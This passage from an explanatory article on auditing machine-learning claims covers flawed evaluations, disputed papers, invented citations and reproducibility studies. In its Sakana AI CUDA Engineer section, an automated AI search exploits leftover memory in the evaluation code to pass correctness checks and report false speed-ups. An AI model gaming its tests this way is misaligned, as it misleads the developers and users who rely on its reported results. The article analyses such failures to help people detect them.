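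A reader can tell from a figure that is too good that something is wrong with the test, but not how good the defence really is, since a badly tested defence might still work. Carlini needed the code to measure that. Changing only one line also rules out most of the explanations usually offered for a failed replication, such as different settings or a misread description.

When Carlini told the authors about the bug, they changed the defence and added a component that the paper had not described. That component also had a bug, and correcting one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline. After Carlini published these findings, the authors changed the defence again, and another one-line change to the test brought robust accuracy back to 0%. The first version of the critique, posted on 6 May 2024, already covered the added component. The revised version followed on 27 May, so the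 authors' second change and Carlini's response to it took three weeks at most.

The authors may still find a version of the defence that works, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the altered images through the classifier and checking that it misclassifies them. A failed attack may mean that the defence is good or that the attack was poorly done, and a reader has to study the evaluation code to tell which.

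### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In the gzip and SABRE cases, people wrote faulty code and then misjudged what it measured. The AI CUDA Engineer case also involved an automated search, which was rewarded for high scores and found a fault that the system's makers had missed.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels. The AI CUDA Engineer wrote many versions of a kernel, tested them, and started the next round from the fastest correct ones. Sakana said its kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software. It also released thousands of the kernels, with their measured speeds.

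Users on X began running the released kernels almost at once. One user tested a kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times and found it was about three times slower than PyTorch.

Sakana's evaluation code was supposed to reject kernels that gave wrong answers. It ran the PyTorch version, then the new kernel on the same input, and compared the outputs. According to the user, the false result occurred because the kernel had picked up the answer from memory. When a program finishes with a block of memory, the computer usually marks the block as free without erasing it, so the next program may get the same block with the old numbers still in it. If those numbers are the PyTorch answer, a kernel that does almost no work will pass the comparison and run extremely fast.

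A search that keeps whatever scores best will eventually keep a kernel that benefits from a flaw in the test, even if nobody intended to cheat. The larger the flaw, the better that kernel will look, so the top results on a leaderboard most need checking.

Within days, Sakana confirmed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised, said it was closing the loopholes and promised to revise the paper. The 150-fold result came from one kernel among thousands, so the user's rerun couldn't show how much of the overall speed-up was real. Sakana had to repeat the measurements with a stricter test to find out.

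Simple arithmetic could also have shown that something was wrong here. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers by the ordinary method takes about 137 billion operations. A chip that can do 50 trillion operations a second needs at least 2.7 milliseconds for that, and PyTorch's routines already run fairly close to the chip's limit. A kernel that finishes in a hundredth of the time hasn't done the multiplication. Readers still need the kernel's code to see what it did instead, and Sakana deserves some credit for releasing so many kernels that outsiders could find the problem in about a day.

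### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The next audit, of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), found no bug. Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released HRM in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, very few compared with language models. They reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, which was higher than some much larger commercial models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

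"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" credits the results of its model, HRM, to a design that connects a slow module for abstract planning with a fast one for detailed computation. The paper compares this arrangement to the way the brain works at several speeds.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested the released code and published the results in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on puzzles that the foundation keeps hidden from developers, which is lower than the reported 40.3% but still strong for a model of its size. It scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

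The drop from 40% on the public puzzles to 32% on the hidden ones could be due to chance. With 400 public puzzles and 100 hidden ones, the standard errors are about 2.5 and 4.7 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points. The hidden puzzles could also be a little harder, or the authors may have unintentionally tuned the model to the public ones.

ARC Prize tested the explanation with an ablation, changing one part of the program at a time and measuring the score again on the public puzzles. When the team replaced the two modules with a transformer (the standard design for language models) of about the same size, the score stayed within about five points of the original, even though nobody had tuned the settings for the transformer. The hierarchy that the model is named for therefore contributed little to the score.

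HRM's outer loop mattered much more. The program produces an answer, feeds it back in and tries to improve it, and it can repeat this several times. The paper has relatively little on this loop. One round of refinement added 13 points over none, and going from one round to eight roughly doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training.

ARC Prize also examined HRM's training data, which includes the example pairs, but not the test answers, from the puzzles it will be tested on. The rules allow this, and it isn't data leakage in the usual sense. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from learning each test puzzle's own examples, and comparatively little came from skills carried over from other puzzles. HRM must be retrained before it can attempt a new puzzle,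 which readers might not expect from the word "reasoning" in the title.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the two-module hierarchy but kept the repeated refinement, training a single network with 7 million parameters. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" (HRM) correctly reported that a small model can do well on ARC puzzles, but the audit undercut its main explanation, the model's hierarchy. Without the code, ARC Prize could still have checked the score by having the authors run HRM on the hidden puzzles, but that check would have made the paper look better supported than it was. People building on the result would then probably have worked on the hierarchy.

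### What single cases can and cannot establish

Examining a case this closely shows how an error got into a result and why its authors didn't notice it, which can help in auditing other papers. In both the gzip and the CUDA case, for example, the code being scored had access to the correct answer, through the tie rule in the first and leftover memory in the second. An auditor can look for this problem in any evaluation code by checking where the ground truth is stored and which parts of the program can read it before the answer is final.

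These cases also suggest testing an evaluation with a program that should fail. AG News has four equally common topics, so a program that picks a label at random should score 25%. If it picked two labels at random, independently, the gzip code would give it 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, because that code counts an answer as correct if either label is right. Similarly, a kernel that returns its block of memory unchanged should fail Sakana's check, and if it passes, the check is broken. These tests take minutes, and authors could run them before publishing.

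These cases don't show how common such errors are, because readers didn't pick the papers at random. They checked results that were spreading quickly online or seemed too good, and a defence in a field where Carlini already expected to find broken ones. The examples in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), are not a random sample either. Their list of publicly contested papers includes two that won outstanding-paper awards at ICML, two from *Nature* and a foundational one from OpenAI.

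Striking papers may contain more errors than ordinary ones, because an error that inflates a score is one way to get a striking result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have such an error, and 10 of those 50 report striking results, as do 19 of the 950 sound papers. Readers who check only the 29 striking papers will find errors in 10 of them, or 34%, although the rate across all 1,000 papers is 5%. Authors add to the problem because they search their code for bugs when a score is disappointingly low, but are more likely to start writing the paper when it is high.

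Some biases work in the other direction. Papers without code can't appear among these cases, and their authors may have made more mistakes or fewer. Some readers who find an error never write it up. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimiser had been compared with a badly tuned baseline, but only posted this on Twitter, believing that the field wouldn't value a publication about it. Readers who check a paper and find nothing wrong have even less reason to publish, so nobody knows how many checks it took to find the known errors. Schaeffer and colleagues say they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques of published papers is scarce.

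To estimate an error rate, auditors have to choose papers before knowing which look suspicious and report every result, including the uninteresting ones.

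## What public reviews and comments brought to light

Because ICLR takes public comments during the discussion, someone who finds an error can tell the authors, the reviewers and the public at once. The comments are dated, which later helps establish who knew about a problem and when. In the 2026 round, public threads contributed to the withdrawal of an Apple benchmark and the correction of a Google paper. Outsiders also searched the public submissions for references to papers that don't exist.

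### Apple's withdrawn puzzle benchmark

*PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,044 visual puzzles for testing models that handle both pictures and text. Four of the six authors worked at Apple. In one task, the model solves a puzzle, and in the other, it has to find the first wrong step in a step-by-step solution that contains a deliberate mistake.

The team took the puzzles and their solutions from an exercise book. OpenAI's model o3 rewrote each solution as numbered steps. The team then picked a step at random, and o3 rewrote it to contain a mistake and changed the later steps to fit. The number of that step became the ground truth for the mistake-finding task.

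Lei Yang, a researcher, described on Reddit how he tested a model on these puzzles. The model scored far lower than he expected, and he found that the released code sent models the name of the image file instead of the image. Correcting this lowered the score further. Yang then read the first 20 questions his model had got wrong and found clear errors in the ground truth for six of them.

Yang reported the errors on GitHub. The authors answered briefly and closed the report, then reopened it when he objected. After ICLR published the reviews on 11 November 2025, Yang saw that none of the five reviewers had noticed the problem, so he described it in a public comment on OpenReview. The authors withdrew the paper the next day. Yang could not have posted the comment after 28 November, when ICLR froze public comments in response to the identity leak.

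Yang concluded that up to 30% of the ground truth might be wrong. That figure is six out of 20 questions, with a standard error of about 10 points, and the 20 weren't a random sample. Wrong ground truth makes a correct answer look like a failure, so faulty questions are more common among the ones a good model fails. If the model failed half of the benchmark and every question it passed was sound, a 30% error rate among the failures would mean 15% overall. Even that could change the order of models whose scores differ by a few points.

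In their withdrawal notice, Qian and colleagues blamed hallucinations (plausible but false statements) that GPT had introduced into the ground truth. They disputed the importance of the code fault, saying the script was only a dummy example. The published scores give this reply some support, because GPT-5 solved 39.6% of the puzzles, while a model that saw only file names would get about 25% by guessing if each puzzle had four options. But most of the other models scored below 28%, so the scores alone aren't enough to establish that every run was sound.

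A close reader of the paper could have guessed where the ground truth went wrong. The team wrote that annotators had reviewed all the solutions with planted mistakes, but did not describe a similar check of the correct solutions after o3 rewrote them. If o3 accidentally made an error in step 2 while rewriting a solution and later planted one in step 4, the ground truth would be step 4, and a model that correctly answered "step 2" would get no credit.

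This kind of fault penalises careful models most, and the published results may reflect this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, found the first mistake in 57.0% of solutions, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the best model at solving the puzzles. Faulty ground truth is one possible explanation, and the result is a good reason to read some of the questions.

The withdrawal applied only to ICLR. The NeurIPS 2025 site lists the same benchmark under a different title, *Where did the Reasoning Go Wrong?*, and someone who finds it there may not learn of Yang's comment. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, a reader added a warning to the *PRISM-Bench* page that links to the OpenReview thread.

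### The dispute over TurboQuant and RaBitQ

Yang and the Apple team eventually agreed that the ground truth was faulty. The two sides in the TurboQuant dispute still disagreed about much of it after stating their cases.

TurboQuant is a method of quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits and some loss of precision. Language models keep long lists of numbers, called vectors, for the text they have processed, and quantising these saves a lot of memory. A few very large numbers in a vector make this harder, because the limited set of levels to which numbers are rounded must then cover a wide range. *TurboQuant*, by Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, first rotates each vector at random. For example, a rotation can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length but no outlier. After a random rotation the numbers follow a known distribution, so the method can use the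 same levels for any data.

An earlier method, RaBitQ, also rotates vectors at random before rounding them. Its developers submitted it to a database conference in October 2023 and posted it publicly in May 2024, about a year before TurboQuant appeared. ICLR accepted TurboQuant in January 2026. Google then promoted it widely, advertising a sixfold reduction in memory and up to eight times the speed with no loss of accuracy. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* that those figures come mainly from comparisons with uncompressed vectors, so they don't show whether TurboQuant improves on RaBitQ.

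Jianyang Gao, the first author of RaBitQ, made three objections in a public statement, and the RaBitQ team also posted a comment on OpenReview. Gao writes in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* that the team had raised the same problems by email before the paper went to ICLR.

One objection concerned how the TurboQuant paper described RaBitQ. It presented RaBitQ as a way of projecting a grid onto a sphere and left out the random rotation, the step the two methods most obviously share. The TurboQuant team replied that random rotation was a standard technique that predated RaBitQ, and that their contribution was to derive the exact distribution of the rotated numbers and design the levels around it. They may well be right about that, but it doesn't explain the omission. Readers need to know if the closest earlier method uses the same step so they can judge what is new.

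Gao also objected to TurboQuant's claim that RaBitQ's guarantees were suboptimal, probably because of a loose analysis. The RaBitQ team had published a proof that its method achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The TurboQuant team replied that RaBitQ's main theorem fixed the number of bits only up to such a factor, and that this wasn't precise enough.

Their point has some substance. Each extra bit per number typically cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so four bits reduce it by a factor of 256 and eight bits by a factor of 65,536. A theorem that doesn't distinguish four bits from eight therefore gives little information about the error. But the TurboQuant authors also conceded in the thread that the stronger result did follow from the proofs in the RaBitQ paper's appendix, which they had since studied, and said they would correct their manuscript.

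The experimental objection is the easiest for an outsider to assess. The TurboQuant team timed its own method on an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics chip, and RaBitQ in Python on a single processor core. For vectors of 1,536 numbers, the paper reported about 2,268 seconds for RaBitQ and 0.0013 seconds for TurboQuant, a ratio of 1.7 million. That ratio reflects differences in hardware and programming as well as in the methods, and nobody can separate these effects without running both methods on the same machine.

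The TurboQuant authors replied that speed was not central to their paper, which was about how much accuracy survives at a given level of compression. According to BestHub's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, critics asked why the paper had included such an unequal timing test at all. The reply narrows the criticism, since a bad timing test doesn't affect measurements of accuracy, but it doesn't defend the test itself.

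The two sides also disagreed about the timing of the complaint. The TurboQuant authors noted that their paper had been public since April 2025 and that the public objections came only after it became famous. The RaBitQ team said the authors had privately acknowledged the problems but left them in the paper. The private emails would be better evidence on this than the OpenReview thread, which shows only when each side went public.

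In *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, Gao and colleagues compared both methods under matching conditions and reported that they couldn't reproduce some of TurboQuant's results from its released implementation. They have an obvious interest in the outcome. Dettmers (2026), a researcher known for work on quantisation, has less of a stake and wrote in May that he couldn't replicate the TurboQuant paper either, but his short Twitter post gives readers nothing to check. Someone from neither team would need to publish a full comparison, with the code, to settle whether TurboQuant compresses better.

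### Invented references in the 2026 submissions

A language model asked for a reference will sometimes make one up, often by mixing real papers' titles and authors. Checking a reference takes a few minutes and little knowledge of the field. Because every ICLR submission is public, outsiders could check their references in bulk.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its reference checker on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The program searched online for each cited work and flagged 90 papers with at least one reference it couldn't find. Employees then examined these papers by hand. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues list the 50 papers in which they confirmed an invented reference, with an example from each, in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*. One paper credited a 2019 work to the "MIT Climate Group" and gave its web address as example.com.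 Another cited a real, well-known paper but got every author wrong.

The company stressed that reviewers had already read all of these papers, and that some had an average rating of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been accepted. On its own list, two papers averaged 8, another two averaged 6, and 35 of the 50 averaged below 4. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* applied the company's remark about the top papers to the whole group. So reviewers mostly missed the hallucinated references, or at least didn't mention them, but they still gave most of the papers low ratings.

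ICLR had already announced that it would hold authors in breach of its code of ethics for invented references, and thanked the community for finding problems that become visible only at scale. It then checked the submissions itself, using a program that extracted the references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. Area chairs examined whatever the program flagged, and the program chairs, who run the conference, re-examined it, so at least three people considered each flagged paper. ICLR desk rejected every paper with a confirmed case, regardless of its reviews, and let authors appeal.

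These human checks were essential. ICLR said its program produced many false accusations, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English. GPTZero flagged 90 papers in a sample of 300, and people confirmed only 50 of them (56%). At that rate, a scan of all 20,000 submissions would flag over 2,600 papers without confirmation. GPTZero's claim of 99% accuracy refers to the share of flawed references that the program catches, and the company admits that false alarms are more common than misses. One critic quoted by BetaKit misread the claim to mean that only about 200 submissions would be flagged wrongly.

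ICLR hasn't published how many papers it rejected for invented references. The total can't exceed 779, the number of desk rejections for all causes, which is 4% of the 19,525 submissions. If GPTZero's rate of 50 in 300 held across all submissions, around 3,250 would contain invented references.

Withdrawals probably explain part of this gap. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, which may have included many of the low-rated ones on GPTZero's list. GPTZero also didn't say how it chose its 300 papers, so they may not be typical. People can also disagree about which errors to count. The company counted a reference with the right first three authors and seven wrong ones, which another judge might blame on careless use of software. It also had a commercial reason to count generously. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had since hired the company to check future submissions.

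If a paper contains an invented reference, nobody checked that part of the text properly. That is a reason to look harder at the rest, though it doesn't show that the paper's experiments are wrong.

### How to read a record as evidence

A useful first step is to download the version the reviewers read, the last revision from the review discussion and the final paper, and compare them with a program that marks the differences. Changes to tables matter most. If a score has changed, the discussion should contain a reason, such as a corrected bug or a longer training run. An unexplained change may have an innocent cause, but it is worth asking the authors about.

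A revised paper needs as much checking as the original. The Decoder reports that a reviewer of BrainMIND, a paper from researchers at Georgia Tech and Tsinghua University, found references to works that didn't exist. The authors uploaded a revision, but readers then found further errors, and the authors withdrew the paper. An auditor can compare the two reference lists to see which entries the authors replaced, then look up both the new entries and the unchanged ones.

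A rebuttal may also contain an experiment that the final paper leaves out. Suppose a reviewer of the animal program asks the authors to train the baseline with the same optimiser as the new method. They reply that the baseline then reaches 83%, which satisfies the reviewer, but the final paper still compares the new method's 84% with the old baseline score of 80%. Only readers of the review thread can see that most of this four-point gain came from the optimiser. Authors often run such experiments in a few days and may never release the code, so the 83% needs checking too.

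Promises are harder to track, because "we will clarify this in the final version" can mean a new section or half a sentence. BestHub reports that a reviewer who had given TurboQuant a high score later complained in public. The reviewer wrote that the similarity to RaBitQ had been clear during reviewing, but that the final paper didn't discuss how the designs differed and mentioned RaBitQ only in the appendix. An auditor can test this complaint by searching the reviews and replies for "RaBitQ", noting exactly what the authors agreed to add, and then searching the final paper for the same word. If the promised discussion is missing, the complaint is justified, however good the method is. Searching both the conference version and the preprint will also show whether either credits RaBitQ's theoretical guarantee, as the authors later promised.

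Some parts of a review record prove less than they seem to. About a quarter of ICLR's 2026 submissions were withdrawn, mostly without any public accusation, so a withdrawal counts as an admission only if the authors say why, as the Apple team did. An unanswered comment is also ambiguous, since the authors may not have seen it if it was posted months after the decision. ICLR reset the 2026 scores to their pre-discussion values, so an auditor has to read a reviewer's replies to find out whether a rebuttal changed the reviewer's mind.

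## Samples of papers reproduced by hand

Several teams have each tried to reproduce a set of papers by hand and counted how often they succeeded. Their success rates range from 25% to 86%, but are hard to compare because the teams defined success differently.

### Thirty highly cited AI papers

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because these needed new data or special hardware. Seven of the remaining 22 had code and data online, so the team could run the original code, although it had to write some missing parts. The other 15 had only data online, so the team had to implement each method from the paper's description, which made those attempts replications.

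The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper. It defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so some papers contained dozens. An experiment passed if its numbers matched the paper's, or differed but supported the same conclusion. A paper counted as a success if all its completed experiments passed, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did.

| Material released | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No experiment completed |
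|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, six of the seven papers with code passed (86%), compared with five of the 15 without it (33%). The sample is small, and assigning the 11 passes to the 22 papers at random would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

The rule is also lenient because it ignores unfinished experiments. The five papers with code that counted as full successes contained 55 experiments, of which the team completed only 19. One paper counted as a success after the team completed one of its ten experiments.

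### Does code help, or do careful authors release it?

Papers with code may do better because the code fills gaps in the description, or because careful authors, whose papers would have held up anyway, are more likely to release code. The comparison by Gundersen and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The tasks also differed, because the team could run existing code for one group but had to write its own for the data-only group, which usually takes longer. The team got no result for five data-only papers, three because the 40 hours ran out and two because the paper explained too little. Those five papers may be sound. Without them, five of the remaining ten data-only papers passed.

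In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported on 255 papers that he tried to implement between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. The oldest dated from 1984. He counted a paper as replicated if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway on the numbers, so a measured speed-up of 300-fold was close enough to a claimed 700-fold. By this rule, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

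Raff, who did not look at the released code, found no clear link between whether a paper had code and how easy it was to replicate. A difference as large as the one he saw would turn up by chance about one time in five. If released code were mainly a sign of careful authors, the papers that had it should have been easier to replicate even without using it. The result suggests that code helps because auditors can run it.

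The test is far from conclusive because it could have missed a moderate link. Raff also excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing its results. That probably removed some hard papers with code, which would make papers with code look easier to replicate than they were. A direct test would be to give two teams the same papers and show only one team the code.

Raff recounts in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* that he emailed 50 authors with questions. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The cause is again unclear, since the replies may have supplied missing details, or helpful authors may also write clearer papers. Gundersen and colleagues cite this result as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after Raff contacted the authors, but the lower figure covers all 255 papers and the higher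 one covers only the 26 with replies. He replicated only 46% of the 50 papers he asked about, presumably because he wrote mostly when he was stuck.

The two studies differ on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. In Raff's sample of 255 papers, those that stated their hyperparameters were much more likely to be reproduced. Gundersen and colleagues found no such pattern, but their sample had only 22 papers, so Raff's result deserves more weight.

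Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that incomplete or badly documented code hardly matters as long as authors release it. Their evidence for this is weak. Auditors can find a missing seed or version number only in papers that released code, and six of those seven papers passed, so most of these faults were bound to turn up in papers that passed. The evidence on data is better. In five papers, the dataset named in the text didn't match the version online, and in four, the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data for training and testing. None of these papers passed.

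### Recommender systems and weak baselines

A recommender system picks items for a user, such as films or books, from records of what people liked. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 long papers that used neural networks to choose a short list of items for each user. When code or data were missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days.

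The team called a paper reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and they could obtain at least one of its datasets with the original training and test split. Seven of the 18 papers (39%) met this standard. The other 11 may have been correct, but the team couldn't check them this way.

The standard-error formula for an accuracy also works for a success rate. For 7 reproducible papers out of 18, it gives √(0.389 × 0.611/18), or 11.5 percentage points, so the range within two standard errors is 16% to 62%. The formula is only approximate for small samples. The more careful Clopper-Pearson method finds the lowest and highest true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the true rate were 17.3%, a sample of 18 would contain seven or more reproducible papers only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 64.3%, seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore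 runs from about 17% to 64%.

The 18 papers were all the relevant ones the team found at those conferences, so the rate for those conferences is 39%. The interval matters when someone applies that figure to recommender research in general or to machine learning as a whole, because it treats the 18 papers as a random sample from a larger group. Even then, it covers only chance variation in sampling, and papers at other conferences may differ systematically.

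The team then compared the seven reproducible methods with simple baselines. One finds users with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. Another recommends the most popular items to everyone. The team tried 35 settings for each baseline that had settings to tune. For the neural methods, it used the settings that the original papers reported as best.

The 2018 paper on Collaborative Memory Networks, a neural recommendation method, reported that the method beat every baseline on three datasets, but it didn't say how the baselines were tuned. Such methods are usually scored by hit rate, the share of tests in which the top five recommendations include an item the user liked that was hidden from the program. In the reproduction, the neural method scored 80.7% on a dataset of scientific articles, while the similar-users baseline scored 82.1%. On Epinions, a dataset of product ratings, the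 neural method scored 42.0% and the list of popular items scored 54.3%. The original paper hadn't included that list in its comparison.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh beat the simple baselines but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. A larger follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The papers that proposed these neural methods all count as successes in a reproducibility rate, although the claim that mattered most to readers, that the new method was better, did not hold up.

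### Data leakage and software defects

Data leakage inflates a new method's own score, unlike a weak baseline, which makes the method look better by comparison. Leakage from duplicated texts, as in the gzip datasets, is easy to detect. Other forms arise during data preparation and are harder to find.

Suppose a team wants to predict civil wars from a table with one row per country and year, but many rows lack a figure for economic growth. The team fills each gap with the average for similar rows before dividing the table into training and test data. If "similar" includes whether a war broke out, missing values might become −4% in war years and +3% in peaceful years. A model that learns to predict war whenever growth is negative will then be right on every filled row of the test data, because the filled values were calculated using the outcome it is supposed to predict. In a real forecast,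 nobody would know yet whether a war was coming, so the gaps couldn't be filled this way.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields that use machine learning and re-examined published papers on predicting civil war. Some of those papers had claimed that complex models predicted wars far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leakage using the papers' released code and data, and the advantage largely disappeared once they corrected it. Their survey can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it gathers papers in which someone had already found a problem.

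*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 studies from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. Software defect prediction tries to identify the parts of a program most likely to contain bugs. Two people read each paper and looked for nine possible issues, but the team didn't rerun any experiments.

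They recorded 427 issues, and only one paper had none. Some of these issues don't make a result wrong, such as a missing link to the code (82 papers) or a paywall (50 papers). About half (219) concerned the design or analysis of the experiment. In 31 papers, the authors either hadn't tested the model on separate data or hadn't made clear whether they had. Testing a model on its own training data is the simplest form of leakage, and it can let the model score well by memorising the answers.

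The most common issue was a misleading measure of performance, which the team found in 68 papers. Plain accuracy is one example. If 10% of a program's files contain bugs, a model that labels every file bug-free is 90% accurate but finds no bugs.

Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code. Sixty-seven linked to or clearly identified their data, but 24 of those 67 had at least one broken link. The number of issues per paper didn't fall over the five years. Even without code, a reader could notice that two papers had phrases such as "novel insects" where one would expect "new bugs". Such phrases usually mean that someone has disguised copied text by running it through translation software.

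Reading with a checklist shows where errors could have entered, but usually not whether they did. Other audits looked for contradictions in the published numbers. Destefanis and colleagues cite one by Fazekas and Kovács, who found inconsistent scores in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers on medical images. In an earlier audit of defect prediction, members of the Destefanis team found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers. These rates are closer to true error rates, although checking arithmetic catches only some kinds of error.

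### Reasoning results in language models

In early 2025, many papers claimed that reinforcement learning had made small language models better at mathematics. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) downloaded the released models and scored them with the same software on the same type of hardware. They chose the best settings for each model and averaged ten runs with different seeds on the smaller tests.

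The best-known of these tests is AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Another test, MATH500, has 500 problems. The table shows some of the team's results for models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
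| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the team found no significant gain. Of nine models trained from this starting point, it judged only DeepScaleR to be robustly better across the tests. Two of the other eight were meant to give shorter answers, so an unchanged score isn't a failure for them.

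The team seems to have judged FastCuRL too harshly. They said the model's gains didn't carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but FastCuRL beat the starting model on all six tests. Its 4.7-point lead on AIME 2025 has a standard error of about 2.0 points, based on the reported spread between seeds, so luck with the seeds probably doesn't explain it. The small number of problems adds uncertainty, but that applies to DeepScaleR too.

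Small details of the test setup changed the scores considerably. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. The team also scored two models with two common evaluation programs. The first model got 26.6% from both programs, but the second got 22.2% from one and 17.7% from the other. The paper's text describes such differences as generally one or two points. Models also lost points when the program cut off long answers or left out the question format they had learned in training. Two papers can therefore report quite different scores for the same model without an obvious mistake in either.

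Some gains from reinforcement learning were real but limited to one test. LIMR, trained from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its starting model. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and the starting model 8.7%. The greater difficulty of the 2025 problems doesn't explain why the whole gain disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, in which a method suits one test too closely. This can happen even without test problems in the training data, if developers keep whichever version does best on the 2024 exam. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models held up better. One of them, OpenThinker, beat its starting model by about 18 points on both exams.

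In another 2025 audit, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting models' scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, some of which claimed that models improved even with random rewards. They compared each score with the one in the developer's own release or in the "sober look". In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. A model that loses points for badly formatted answers can regain them by learning the format, without getting better at mathematics.

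*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before any such training, and two other papers also got about 64%. If the final score of roughly 70% is right, the gain shrinks from 21 points to about 6.

That calculation mixes two test setups, as a reader objected online. A better setup might also have raised the score after training, leaving the gain as large as before. The critics agreed that someone should test both versions of each model in the same way, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released the trained weights. They added that their main point didn't depend on such a test, because if better test settings alone can produce a similar improvement, the original experiments don't show that training improved reasoning.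 This is a fair defence, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their claims, which may still be true.

*Spurious Rewards* itself reported that the effect often did not appear in other model families, such as Llama 3. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. An auditor who tested only Qwen models could therefore confirm the numbers and still miss how narrow the finding was.

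### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Most of these audits were one-off projects, but the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has organised such work since 2018, when Joelle Pineau launched it at ICLR. In the early editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. Some university courses built their teaching around the challenge.

In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a study must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the organisers then check only that it suits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* specifies that the papers appear in the journal's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. It welcomes confirmations as well as failures to reproduce, and it strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

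The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, with talks and posters scheduled for 10 December in Sydney. The best-paper award went to an audit that used coding agents to check NeurIPS papers. One of the two outstanding-paper awards went to a critique of min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word.

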